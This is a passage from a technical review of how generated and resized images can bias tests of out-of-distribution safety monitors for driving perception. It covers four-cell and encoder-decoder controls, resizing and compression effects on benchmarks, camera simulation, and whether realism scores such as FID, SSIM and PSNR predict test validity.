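One part of the benchmark used objects from the web pasted into images, and a new edition appeared every few months. For the June 2019 edition, Blum and colleagues improved how the pasted objects were processed, adding motion blur, distance blur and glow. The table shows average precision in percent, roughly the share of flagged pixels that belong to an unknown object, averaged over thresholds.

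| Method | Pasted, March | Pasted, June | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability model of the network's internal values | 78.9 | 41.9 | 4.3 |
| Distance to the nearest internal values from training | 50.4 | 36.5 | 3.5 |
| Disagreement between repeated runs of a randomised network | 52.1 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Highest output probability | 17.7 | 17.8 | 1.8 |
| Random scores | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

The probability model ranked first of eleven scores in March, but fifth in June and fifth on the real objects. Blum and colleagues concluded that methods based on internal values are sensitive to visual appearance. The June edition also contained new objects, so the processing may not explain the whole drop. The values in the last column are lower partly because the real objects are small.

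A similar confound can arise without generated images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) took their normal images from two driving datasets and their unusual ones from ImageNet, a general photo collection. The two groups differ in camera and framing as well as in the objects they show. ImageNet may also contain cars, which this test would count as unusual.

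### The four-cell control

To separate the two effects, testers need four groups of images. The numbers below are the mean scores from the first example.

| | Normal scene | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generated image | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Each comparison between two cells answers a different question:

- Real normal against generated normal gives the generator effect, because neither group shows a hazard. An AUROC well above or below 0.5 is a warning. In the example it is 0.86.
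- Real normal against real hazard gives the monitor's performance on the road.
- Generated normal against generated hazard gives the effect of the hazard within generated images.
- Real hazard against generated hazard shows whether the generator changes the score of a hazardous scene as much as that of a normal one.
- Real normal against generated hazard mixes both effects, and this is the comparison that many tests report.

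The generated normal images have to come from the same process as the generated hazards. For example, if a model paints a hazardous object into a photograph, the matching control is an ordinary car painted in by the same model.

Since real hazards are scarce, testers may generate both classes and compare only those. This removes the confound if the two effects add, meaning that the generator shifts normal and hazardous scores by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged. With *m* for the mean score of a cell, the condition on the means is

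$$(m_{\text{generated hazard}} - m_{\text{generated normal}}) - (m_{\text{real hazard}} - m_{\text{real normal}}) = 0$$

In the example, both differences are 0.5, so the generated images give the correct AUROC of 0.64. Suppose instead that the generator draws fog much denser than real fog, so that the generated hazards have a mean of 3.0. The comparison within generated images then gives an AUROC of 0.86, although the real value is still 0.64.

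The effects of the generator and the hazard may not add. A generator may exaggerate the hazard, and it may also process hazardous frames with an extra network, as Xie and colleagues' generator did. A fog filter applied after generation weakens the generator's fine traces along with the rest of the picture, so the generator effect could be smaller in fog than in clear air. Testers need some images of real hazards to check whether the effects add.

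Only 5% of generated normal images would exceed an alarm threshold of 3.145, but at that threshold the monitor would catch just 0.4% of real hazards. Engineers should therefore set the threshold using real normal images, which are easy to obtain.

*SENSE-VAD* (2026), a benchmark for unusual events in driving videos, includes scenes rendered in CARLA and real clips of both normal driving and staged events, such as a person behaving erratically beside a road. The real clips are meant to reveal models that score well only because they have learned what CARLA's rendering looks like. This approach only works for events that people can stage safely.

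### Measurements with a missing cell

Monitor scores on generated images of ordinary driving are hard to find in research from 2025 and 2026. The closest driving study, *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026), covers other cases. The researchers added fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-day photographs, using four generative image editors and two libraries of filters, and measured how much the results differed from real photographs of the same conditions.

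For this, Ruck and colleagues used CLIP, a pretrained model that turns an image into a list of 768 numbers. A Mahalanobis distance measures how far such a list is from the centre of a group, adjusted for the group's spread. They calculated this distance to the real images of one condition and subtracted the distance to the real images of all four conditions together.

| Condition | Other real images | Best generative editor |
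|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Rain | 0.2 | 9.1 |
| Fog | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| Night | 2.0 | 130.3 |

The two filter libraries had average distances of about 202 and 300 across the four conditions. Generated hazards therefore do not occupy the same region of this space as real hazards, even when a strong editor makes them.

A monitor measures the distance from normal images, so these distances are not monitor scores. They also do not isolate the generator's effect. The edited images started as clear-day scenes, and Ruck and colleagues attribute part of the gap to structural differences between those scenes and the real bad-weather ones. Some edits also changed the content. In one foggy image, the editor removed a black car and a white van. It would be useful to pass the same 40 photographs through each editor without changing the weather. Comparing the results with the originals would fill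 the generated-normal cell.

Outside driving research, Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, compared small photographs from ten classes, including cars and trucks, with images of the same classes from two generators. They used DINOv3, another pretrained vision model, and projected its output onto a two-dimensional map. For cars, the centre of the generated images was 1.23 units from the centre of the real ones with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 0.56 units with EDM. When they used CLIP instead of DINOv3, the order reversed, with distances of 1.39 for Stable Diffusion and 1.82 for EDM. Distances on such maps are rough, but they suggest that the generator effect depends on both the generator and the features a monitor uses, so a control for one combination may be of little use for another.

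### What generators leave in the pixels

Research on detecting generated images helps explain what causes the generator effect. Most detectors are meant to expose fake pictures online, but the traces they find can also affect a driving monitor.

The decoder at the end of many diffusion models is one source of traces. When it receives only four numbers for each patch of pixels, as in the Wisconsin model, it has to fill in most of the fine detail from what it learned in training. Every image from the generator passes through this decoder, whatever the scene, so all of them can contain the same traces.

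Four numbers are also too few to record the sensor noise in a whole patch. The decoder can produce something that looks like grain, but not the grain a particular camera would have added.

Researchers can reveal such differences by splitting an image into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as the brightening of the sky towards the horizon, while high frequencies describe sharp edges and grain. In *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*, Duan (2025) passed photographs through the encoders and decoders of several generators. The photographs took on high-frequency patterns similar to those in images fully generated by the same model, and these patterns differed between models.

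*Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports that photographs processed in this way contain more high-frequency content than the originals. A detector that examines frequencies flagged 93% of the processed images, although they looked identical to the originals. The detection rate fell sharply when the researchers removed a small part of the highest frequencies. The originals probably contain less high-frequency content because JPEG compression had already removed fine detail from them. Frames taken directly from a car's camera may be less compressed and noisier, so the difference could be smaller or even reversed.

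### The encoder-decoder control

Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, faced a similar confound when they trained a detector. If the real and generated training images differ in subject, size or file format, the detector may learn those differences instead of the generator's traces. They therefore passed about 179,000 real photographs through a diffusion model's encoder and decoder and left out the denoising steps that create new content. If *E* is the encoder and *D* the decoder, each photograph *x* becomes

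$$\hat{x} = D(E(x))$$

The reconstruction *x̂* shows almost exactly the same scene as the real photograph *x* but carries the decoder's traces. A detector trained only to distinguish *x* from *x̂* recognised 95% to 100% of fully generated images from six groups of generators and correctly classified 99.9% of real photographs. The traces it had learned from the reconstructions were therefore also present in fully generated images.

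In another experiment, Sundara Rajan and colleagues replaced the photographs with abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs. The detector trained on these patterns and their reconstructions still recognised at least 98% of the unprocessed generated images, though it wrongly flagged about 15% of real photographs as generated. This is strong evidence that the traces depend little on what an image shows.

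The same step can serve as a control for a safety monitor:

1. Collect real images of normal driving, plus any real images of the hazard.
2. Pass each image through the encoder and decoder of the generator that produced the test images, without denoising and without changing the image size.
3. Save both versions in the same file format and process them identically from then on.
4. Subtract the monitor score of the original from that of the reconstruction.

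The average difference is the part of the generator effect that comes from the encoder and decoder. Each pair shows the same scene, so differences between scenes largely cancel out and a modest number of images may be enough. If the average difference is close to zero, the decoder's traces probably do not explain a high test result. If real hazard images are available, testers can also check whether the difference is the same for hazardous and normal scenes.

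The file format in step 3 is easy to overlook. In *AEROBLADE*, Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) found that an earlier detector, DIRE, performed very poorly, classifying almost every image as generated. They suspect that its developers had compressed the real training images as JPEGs but saved the generated ones in a lossless format. The detector could then have learned to tell them apart by their compression. Resizing can create a similar shortcut.

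The encoder and decoder must also match the generator. In Duan's experiments, a detector trained on reconstructions from Stable Diffusion recognised 97% of that model's images but only 17% of those from the related model SDXL. Sundara Rajan and colleagues' detector recognised less than 10% of images from Flux, which uses 16 numbers per patch, whereas most versions of Stable Diffusion use 4. A team that generates its hazard images with Flux therefore cannot rely on a control made with Stable Diffusion.

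Even a matching control captures only part of the generator effect, because it leaves out the denoising network, which determines what appears in the scene and can make objects too typical or lighting too even. Chen and colleagues compared generated images with real photographs in a feature space. Reconstructions were closest to the photographs, images that had also gone through some noising and denoising were further away, and images generated from text were the furthest. A score difference of zero in the control therefore does not rule out a generator effect from denoising. Testers could include the denoising network in the control by adding a little noise to the compressed image and having the model remove it, but this also begins to change details of the scene.

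The reconstruction can also lose features of the original. Sundara Rajan and colleagues found that compression artefacts from the WebP image format may not survive it. If they do not, the two versions differ in compression artefacts as well as in the decoder's traces. Small objects, such as distant pedestrians, also need to be checked for loss.

### Which monitors are most exposed

Monitors that reconstruct the image are probably among the most exposed to this problem. One of them, SelfOracle, treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of approaching failure. *EvoEye* includes SelfOracle among its baselines, so this type of monitor was still in use in 2026.

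In a study not about driving, Ricker and colleagues passed 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven generators through the autoencoders of three diffusion models and measured the reconstruction errors. The errors were consistently lower for the generated images. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the real photographs, the method detected between 96% and 99.9% of the generated images. Areas painted into real photographs also had lower errors than their surroundings.

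This would reverse the worked example. A monitor that treats large errors as suspicious would rate a generated obstacle as more familiar than a real one. Applying this to a car is an inference, because a driving monitor's autoencoder is trained on road scenes and usually has no connection to the test generator. Ricker and colleagues found the clearest separation when the autoencoder matched the generator, and for some other combinations the separation was close to chance.

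Reconstruction error has another weakness, whether the test image is real or generated. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out in *DUO* that diffusion models may rebuild unusual images as well as normal ones, or even better. For a monitor with this weakness, the hazard effect may be close to zero or negative, and the generator effect could account for most of a good test result.

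Monitors that model raw pixels or simple image statistics should also be highly sensitive to the generator. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reviews evidence that one family of probability models, when trained on raw images, mainly captures relations between neighbouring pixels rather than the meaning of the scene. Decoder traces and missing noise change these relations, so they are likely to shift the monitor's score, but the direction and size of the shift need to be measured for each monitor.

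Distances between the features of large pretrained models depend more on the content of an image, but results from Paxton and colleagues show that these features can still separate generated from real images of the same kind of object. Monitors that use these distances therefore also need the four-cell control.

A monitor can itself contain a generative model. *Anomalies by Synthesis* (2025) describes a detector for off-road vehicles that uses a diffusion model to edit the camera image towards the model's training images. If a similar model had generated the test hazard, the detector might change it less than it would change a hazard in a real photograph. Nobody appears to have measured this.

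The traces should affect output confidence less, since it changes only if they alter the perception network's output. In the Fishyscapes results, the score based on the highest output probability barely changed between March and June, while both methods based on internal values performed worse. This is a single observation, and the confidence score was a poor detector in both editions.

Rules for the output, such as limits on an object's size, are probably the least exposed to traces of the generator. They use only the finished boxes or lanes, so traces that leave these unchanged cannot affect them. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) compared 2,126 real driving images with rendered copies of the same scenes and found that a network can give similar outputs for both while relying on different parts of the image. An activation monitor might therefore react differently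 to the two images even though an output rule would treat them alike.

Generated video is an exception to this low exposure. If the generator makes a pedestrian disappear between two frames, a rule against vanishing pedestrians will raise an alarm. The rule has worked correctly, but the generator caused the event it detected.

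## How resolution, resizing and camera processing alter results

A monitor computes its score from pixels that a camera and several programs have processed. Generated images go through different steps, so a real and a generated image of the same scene can receive different scores even if the generator draws the scene perfectly. The test team's own software causes many of these differences, and the team can remove them.

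### From the lens to the monitor's input

In a typical car camera, each sensor pixel measures only red, green or blue. The camera's processor fills in the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, smooths away some of the sensor noise, brightens dark areas and sharpens edges. Recording software may then compress the picture, and the monitor's software resizes it to a fixed input size.

| Stage | Real frame | Generated frame |
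|---|---|---|
| Lens and exposure | glare, distortion, motion blur | absent, programmed or imitated |
| Sensor | noise that depends on brightness | absent, programmed or imitated |
| Colour processing | done by the camera | imitates the finished look of the training photographs |
| Original size | for example 1600×900 pixels | for example 512×320 or 1280×704 pixels |
| Storage | often compressed in datasets, often uncompressed in the car | often lossless |
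| Resizing for the monitor | usually shrinks the frame | may shrink or enlarge it |

Results also depend on whether fog is added before or after camera processing. Real fog changes the light before the camera processes it, and the camera may respond with a different exposure or stronger contrast. A fog filter changes the finished picture, so this response is missing.

The fog formula also describes amounts of light, whereas stored pixel values follow a curve that reserves more values for dark tones. Suppose a car with a pixel value of 50 and fog with a value of 200 contribute equally. Averaging the pixel values gives 125. Converting them to amounts of light with the common exponent of 2.2, averaging those, and converting back gives 149. A filter that skips the conversion leaves the car 75 grey levels darker than the fog instead of 51. This makes the car easier to detect than it should be,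 and a monitor that measures contrast gets the wrong value.

### How resizing changes the pixels

Suppose a row of pixels crosses a bright post one pixel wide, with a value of 200 against a background of 80. The software shrinks the row to a quarter of its width, so each new pixel replaces four old ones. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one of the four, here the third. Plain bilinear resizing averages the middle two. Antialiased resizing smooths the picture before reducing it, in the simplest case by averaging all four.

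| Position of the post in the group | Nearest neighbour | Plain bilinear | Antialiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 80 | 80 | 110 |
| second | 80 | 140 | 110 |
| third | 200 | 140 | 110 |
| fourth | 80 | 80 | 110 |

As the car moves and the post shifts position in the image, the nearest-neighbour method makes it disappear, reappear at full brightness and disappear again. This is aliasing, in which detail too fine for the new pixel grid turns into flicker, jagged edges or false patterns. Antialiasing keeps the post steady but makes it faint.

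The resizing methods also differ in how much camera noise they remove. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, averaging a block of *k* × *k* pixels divides it by *k*. Shrinking a frame from 900 to 320 rows with antialiasing would then reduce noise of 4 grey levels to about 1.4, while nearest-neighbour resizing would leave it at 4. In practice antialiasing removes less noise than this, because the camera's colour processing has already spread the noise across neighbouring pixels. Antialiased shrinking still makes a generated image without noise harder to tell from a real one.

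Enlarging an image with bilinear resizing makes it blurry, because the new pixels are blends of the old ones. The nearest-neighbour method produces visible blocks instead.

Image libraries can implement the same resizing method differently. Pillow automatically applies antialiasing when it shrinks an image bilinearly, but OpenCV's standard bilinear function does not. Two teams that both report "bilinear resizing to 224×224" can therefore feed their monitors different pixel values from the same image.

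### Benchmarks that rewarded resizing errors

The clearest evidence comes from general image benchmarks published between 2020 and 2024. Most use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles, as the normal images. For the unusual images, researchers shrink larger photographs, such as the indoor and outdoor scenes in the LSUN collection, to the same size.

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that widely used shrunken copies of LSUN and ImageNet contained artificial noise from a faulty resizing step. To measure how much this noise gave away, they built a score that ignores what an image shows. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and compares the sum with the average for the training images:

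$$TV(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} (x_i - x_j)^2, \qquad s(x) = \left|\,TV(x) - \overline{TV}_{\text{train}}\,\right|$$

This score reached an AUROC of 0.957 on LSUN and 0.905 on ImageNet. On LSUN it beat three neural-network detectors in the same paper (0.892 to 0.928). Tack and colleagues then made new versions of both sets with correct resizing, and the smoothness score's AUROC fell to 0.441 on LSUN and 0.528 on ImageNet, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The AUROC of their own detector fell only from 0.975 to 0.903 on LSUN, so the detector had relied much less on the noise. The new sets also contain a different selection of photographs, which may explain a small part of these drops.

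A redesigned benchmark produced similar drops a year later. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested three detectors that had AUROC values between 0.995 and 0.999 on the old benchmark. On the new one, they scored between 0.888 and 0.904. At a threshold that let 95% of normal images pass, the share of unusual images that also passed rose from below 2% to between 51% and 69%. Resizing explains only part of this, because the redesign also corrected labels. The supposedly unusual set had included many pictures of dogs and cats, which CIFAR-10 also contains.

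Two other studies isolated the effect by resizing the same photographs in different ways. In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) trained Glow, a model that assigns a probability to each image, on CIFAR-10. They tested whether low probability could identify photographs of celebrities' faces as unusual. The AUROC was 0.53 with bilinear resizing, 0.76 with Lanczos, which keeps edges sharper, and 0.94 with nearest-neighbour. Earlier papers had disagreed about whether such a model could detect these faces. Their low results were close to the bilinear figure and their high results to the nearest-neighbour figure, so differences in preprocessing may largely explain the disagreement.

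The other study, *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2022), resized 10,000 LSUN images with four methods from Pillow and compared four detectors. The table gives the share of unusual images that passed as normal when the threshold let 95% of normal images pass, so lower is better.

| Detector | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
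| Highest output probability | 41.5% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.3% |
| Energy score | 28.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Gram matrices (internal values of the network) | 1.8% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| Anchoring (the paper's own method) | 7.1% | 13.0% | 13.9% | 14.3% |

The Gram-matrix detector was the best of the four with nearest-neighbour resizing, third with bilinear, and last with the other two methods. A team choosing a monitor from the nearest-neighbour results would have picked one that missed nearly half of the unusual images once the aliasing was gone. Results for the detectors that use the network's output changed much less, as in the Fishyscapes benchmark.

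Resizing can distort a test even when each step is correct. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) used a diffusion model that accepts only 64×64 pixels. Their software therefore enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, which blurred them, and shrank the face photographs, which kept them sharp. The detector separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.999. When Heng and colleagues first shrank the faces to 32×32 pixels and then enlarged both sets in the same way, the AUROC fell to 0.502, which showed that the detector had measured blur. The two sets also differ in ways other than blur, because another version of the detector, built on a diffusion model trained on faces, reached 0.897 with correct resizing.

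The same mistake is easy to make with driving images. Suppose the hazards are generated frames with 320 rows, the normal scenes are real frames with 900 rows, and the monitor's input has 640 rows. The monitor's software enlarges the hazards, which makes them blurry, and shrinks the normal scenes, which stay sharp.

Generated images caused a related problem in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024). They trained a detector to recognise unusual images made with Stable Diffusion, then tested it on ordinary photographs. When they resized the training images with bilinear instead of nearest-neighbour interpolation, the share of unusual test images that passed as normal fell from 48.8% to 33.5%. None of the paper's improvements to the generation method had as large an effect. Performance dropped most when the resizing methods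 in training and testing differed. In the final version, randomly mixing both resizing methods during training lowered the share from 18.6% to 12.8%.

These figures are mainly of historical interest, because newer monitors outperform most of the detectors in these studies and 32×32-pixel photographs differ greatly from current camera images. No driving study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison of resizing methods with a safety monitor. Image content can influence the score more in larger images, but resizing groups of images differently still gives each group its own kind of blur or aliasing.

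### Why a fake-image detector is a poor check

A verdict of "real" from a fake-image detector is not reliable evidence that a generated test image contains no telltale traces, partly because of resolution. *SIDBench* (Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2024) compared eleven such detectors. Many were trained on 256×256-pixel images made by one GAN, and they often recognised images of that size from other GANs with over 90% accuracy.

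On larger, high-quality images from nine newer generators, detectors averaged about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, and the best reached 60%. Schinas and Papadopoulos suggest that traces found in small images may be absent from large ones. The generators changed along with the resolution, so their effects can't be separated. Either way, a verdict of "real" may only mean that the detector doesn't work at that size or for that generator.

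### A pedestrian at 50 metres

Shrinking an image also removes the evidence that the perception network and the monitor need. An object of height *H* at distance *Z* has a height in the image of

$$h = \frac{f\,H}{Z}$$

where *f* is the focal length of the camera in pixels. Assume a focal length of 1,266 pixels and frames of 1600×900 pixels. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing 50 metres away, is then 1,266 × 1.7 / 50 ≈ 43 pixels tall and about 13 wide.

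| Input size | Height | Width | Pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600×900, original | 43 | 13 | 545 |
| 512×320 | 15 | 4 | 62 |
| 224×224, squeezed into a square | 11 | 2 | 19 |
| 224×126, proportions kept | 6 | 2 | 11 |

In the 320-row frame, the pedestrian is as small as one at 141 metres would be in the original. An object detector that needed a figure at least 20 pixels tall could find this pedestrian from 108 metres away in the original frames, 38 metres with 320 rows and 27 metres with 224. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car covers these distances in 7.7, 2.8 and 1.9 seconds.

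If the perception network runs on the smaller frames, it makes more mistakes, so the monitor should catch errors on some frames that the network handles correctly at full size. The monitor's miss rate at 320 rows therefore applies to a less accurate network than the one in the car.

In many designs, the perception network and the monitor use different image sizes. The network may receive the full frame, while the monitor passes a 224×224-pixel version through a pretrained vision model. Many of these models first divide the image into square patches, often 14 pixels wide. The pedestrian then covers about a tenth of one of the 256 patches. If the monitor condenses the whole image into a single list of numbers, a person that small will hardly change the list. Such a monitor can still detect fog or darkness, which affect every patch. To detect a small unknown object on the road, it needs either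 a larger input or separate scores for regions of the image.

Enlarging a generated frame does not restore the detail. A generator that works at 512×320 pixels draws the pedestrian with about 62 pixels. After enlargement to 1600×900, the pedestrian is 43 pixels tall again but blurry. If the perception network misses the pedestrian, the cause may be the blur rather than the hazard in the scene. A monitor that raises an alarm is right about this image, but this is little evidence of how it would perform with a sharp pedestrian at the same distance.

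### Compression and rendered copies

The most direct measurements on driving images come from Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Matters*. They took 2,126 frames from KITTI, a collection of recordings from German roads, and made several altered versions of each:

- JPEG compression at five quality settings, with files between about 6 and 60 times smaller
- compression with VQGAN, an encoder and decoder of the kind used in image generators, at about 30, 110 and 439 times
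- rendered copies of the same drives from two editions of Virtual KITTI, built in the game engine Unity

The object detector YOLO11m and the segmentation network Mask2Former processed every version, and each network's output was compared with its own output for the original frame, not with the correct label. If a network mistakes a bush for a car in the original, it has to make the same mistake in the altered version. This criterion is demanding, but it suits monitor tests because an altered image that removes or adds an error changes the correct output for the monitor.

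No alteration met the criterion, not even JPEG compression at quality 90. Results for small objects varied most. Steinhauser and colleagues concluded that even minor alterations can affect the networks, and they propose confidence intervals as a more practical standard than exact agreement. Their results for the rendered copies may also reflect differences in the scene itself, because the Unity version is a reconstruction. They measured changes in the perception network's errors but didn't test a safety monitor, so the study doesn't show how a monitor's score would change.

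Of the image-difference measures tested, LPIPS, which compares two images by the internal values a neural network computes for them, best predicted the change in output. Its correlation with that change was −0.87 for segmentation and −0.74 for object detection, but only −0.55 for small objects. A small LPIPS value is therefore weak evidence that a distant pedestrian can still be detected after processing.

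The effect of JPEG compression also depends on resizing. JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and discards fine detail within each block. With the camera in the pedestrian example, one block covers about 0.3 metres at a distance of 50 metres in the original frame, and about 0.9 metres after the frame is shrunk to 320 rows. The same quality setting therefore removes hand-sized detail from the original frame and head-sized detail from the smaller one. Compressing an image before shrinking it gives a different result from compressing it afterwards, so the test team has to use the same order for all images.

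### Adding a camera to a generated image

Simulators and image editors can imitate some of the missing camera effects. Noise is the most common, and a filter that adds the same amount everywhere is a poor imitation. Light arrives in random portions, so the noise depends on brightness. If a sensor pixel collects *n* electrons on average and its electronics add noise of *r* electrons, the total noise is

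$$\sigma = \sqrt{n + r^2}$$

With read noise of *r* = 3 electrons, a bright pixel with 10,000 electrons has noise of about 100, or 1% of its signal, while a dark pixel with 100 electrons has noise of about 10, or 10%. The camera then brightens the dark areas, which makes their noise more visible. Uniform noise that matches a sunny road would therefore give a night scene too little noise. A monitor for darkness could perform differently on real night images, which are grainier.

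A more faithful simulation follows the order of the real camera:

1. Convert the pixel values to amounts of light.
2. Apply the blur and distortion of the lens.
3. Keep one colour per pixel, as the sensor does, and add noise that depends on brightness.
4. Run the camera's own colour processing, or a close copy of it.

Simulating the camera works best with a renderer, which can output amounts of light directly. A generative model's output imitates photographs that a camera has already processed. Converting it back to amounts of light is approximate, because areas that have turned pure white have lost their original brightness. The image may also contain imitated grain, in which case the simulation would add noise a second time.

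Motion blur increases with exposure time. If a cyclist crosses the road at 5 metres per second, 20 metres ahead, a daytime exposure of 10 milliseconds smears the outline over about 3 pixels, and a night exposure of 30 milliseconds smears it over about 9. A renderer that computes a single instant draws the cyclist sharp in both cases. Shrinking the image from 900 to 320 rows reduces the daytime smear to about one pixel, which hardly matters, but the night smear is still more than three pixels long.

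Testers can compare how much pixel values vary in real and simulated frames on plain surfaces, such as empty road or clear sky, measuring dark and bright areas separately. They should do this at both the camera's original image size and the monitor's input size, because resizing may remove any difference.

### A matching procedure

The following steps match the processing that real and generated images go through between the original frame and the monitor. They assume that the generator's frames are smaller than the camera's.

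1. **Record the car's own processing.** Note the camera's frame size, its compression, the crop, the resizing function with its library version, and the input sizes of both the monitor and the perception network.
2. **Bring all images to the same original size.** Crop the real frames to the generator's proportions and shrink them to its frame size with antialiasing. This is the correction that Heng and colleagues used. Enlarging the generated frames instead would leave them blurrier than the real ones.
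3. **Use one resizing function from then on.** Apply it to normal and hazardous images alike, including any images used to train the monitor or set its threshold.
4. **Match the compression.** Start from uncompressed recordings if possible. Otherwise, compress both groups once more after step 2 with the same program and quality. The real images still carry weak remains of their first compression, but the strongest traces are then the same.
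5. **Run a score that ignores content.** Calculate the smoothness score from Tack and colleagues for real and generated images of normal driving. An AUROC far from 0.5 means that the groups still differ in sharpness or noise, unless they show very different scenes. A value near 0.5 is encouraging, but the images can still contain generator traces that this score does not measure.
6. **Measure what the shrinking costs.** Run the monitor on the real frames at their full original size too, and compare the scores with those from step 2.
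7. **Repeat the test at several resolutions.** With a 320-row generator, for example, use 320, 224 and 160 rows for both groups, and add 900 and 640 rows for the real images alone. At each size, set the alarm threshold again on real normal images.

For each image size in step 7, the test report should give the monitor's AUROC, its misses and false alarms, and the perception network's error rate. If the ranking of two monitors changes between sizes, the team should choose between them based on the results at the size used in the car.

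Comparing results across image sizes can also show whether a monitor relies on a shortcut. Fog covers the whole picture, so a monitor may detect it about as well at 160 rows as at 320. A distant pedestrian should become harder to detect as the image shrinks. If a monitor still separates the pedestrian images from the rest almost perfectly when the pedestrian covers only a dozen pixels, it is probably responding to something else in those images.

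Matching the resolution of real and generated images can't add detail that the generated images lack. If the car's monitor receives frames with 900 rows and the generated frames have 320, the matched test is fair to both groups of images but covers only the 320-row size. To test distant pedestrians and other small hazards, the team then needs real images at full resolution or a generator that produces larger frames.

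## Whether realism scores predict test validity

Developers of image generators usually report a realism score, which is meant to measure how close their images are to real ones. The score is easy to compute, but it gives a test team good reason to accept a generator only if generators with better scores also produce test results closer to those on real images.

### What FID, SSIM and PSNR compare

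PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares a generated image with its real counterpart pixel by pixel. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. The result is in decibels, and higher values mean greater similarity.

SSIM (structural similarity) also needs paired images. It moves a small window across both and compares their brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark at each position:

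$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

Here *μ* is the mean pixel value in the window, *σ*² is the variance and *σ*ₓᵧ is the covariance between the two images. The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and a score of 1 means the images are identical.

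FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two collections of images and needs no pairs. Inception, a network trained to classify ordinary photographs, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. If *m* is the mean of these numbers over a collection and *C* their covariance matrix, then for real images *r* and generated images *g*

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_r - m_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C_r + C_g - 2\,(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

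A lower FID is better, and 0 means that the two collections have the same mean and covariance. FID depends on the number of images and on the biases of the Inception network, as *When Digital Twins Meet Large Language Models* (2025) notes, so values from different papers are rarely comparable.

All three scores can be good for an image that lacks the one object that matters. The pedestrian at 50 metres in the earlier example covers 545 pixels of a 1600×900 frame. If a generator reproduces the rest of the frame perfectly but leaves out the pedestrian, changing those pixels by 100 grey levels, the PSNR is 42 decibels. If it instead keeps the pedestrian but makes the whole frame 20 grey levels brighter, the PSNR is only 22 decibels. With windows of 11×11 pixels, SSIM would still be about 0.999 without the pedestrian, even if it fell to zero in every window that included any of the pedestrian's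 pixels. FID software normally shrinks each frame to 299×299 pixels, which leaves the pedestrian about 14 pixels tall and 2 wide.

PSNR is also higher for images without camera noise. Two photographs of the same motionless scene, each with independent noise of 4 grey levels, have a PSNR of 33 decibels. A perfect rendering without noise has a PSNR of 36 decibels against either photograph. The rendering therefore scores higher than a second real photograph, although a monitor that responds to noise would treat the two photographs alike and the rendering differently.

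FID has another problem in tests of hazards. If the generated images show fog and the real ones show clear weather, the score reflects both the fog and any differences the generator introduces. A team could improve the score by making the fog thinner.

Some developers account for these weaknesses. *ZYT-World* (2026), which describes a driving world model, interprets PSNR only when the content and the type of distortion stay the same. It measures separately how well small text survives, and runs the same object detector on generated and matching real videos. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reports that rebuilding a recorded scene with 3D Gaussians cut the FID of a CARLA simulation from 245.9 to 37.7, but evaluates the driving system's behaviour separately.

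*Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026) compared common scores on renderings of low, medium and high realism and found that FID and LPIPS were among the scores that best matched the realism its researchers perceived. This agreement with human judgement does not establish that a perception network or a monitor would rank the renderings in the same order.

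### Correlations with the behaviour of driving networks

Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, directly tested whether realism scores predict test validity. They translated simulator images into photographic style with two GANs, CycleGAN and pix2pix. Unlike CycleGAN, pix2pix learned from real photographs paired with their label maps, with an extra penalty for pixel differences. The researchers saved each GAN after about 10%, 50% and 90% of its training, giving six versions of varying quality for each driving task.

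The first task was vehicle detection with YOLOv3, on 1,064 photographs from the German KITTI recordings and their rendered copies. The second was lane keeping with DAVE-2, a network that computes steering values. Its images came from a one-sixteenth-scale model car on an 11-metre indoor track, and the researchers matched 197 real and simulated frames by hand.

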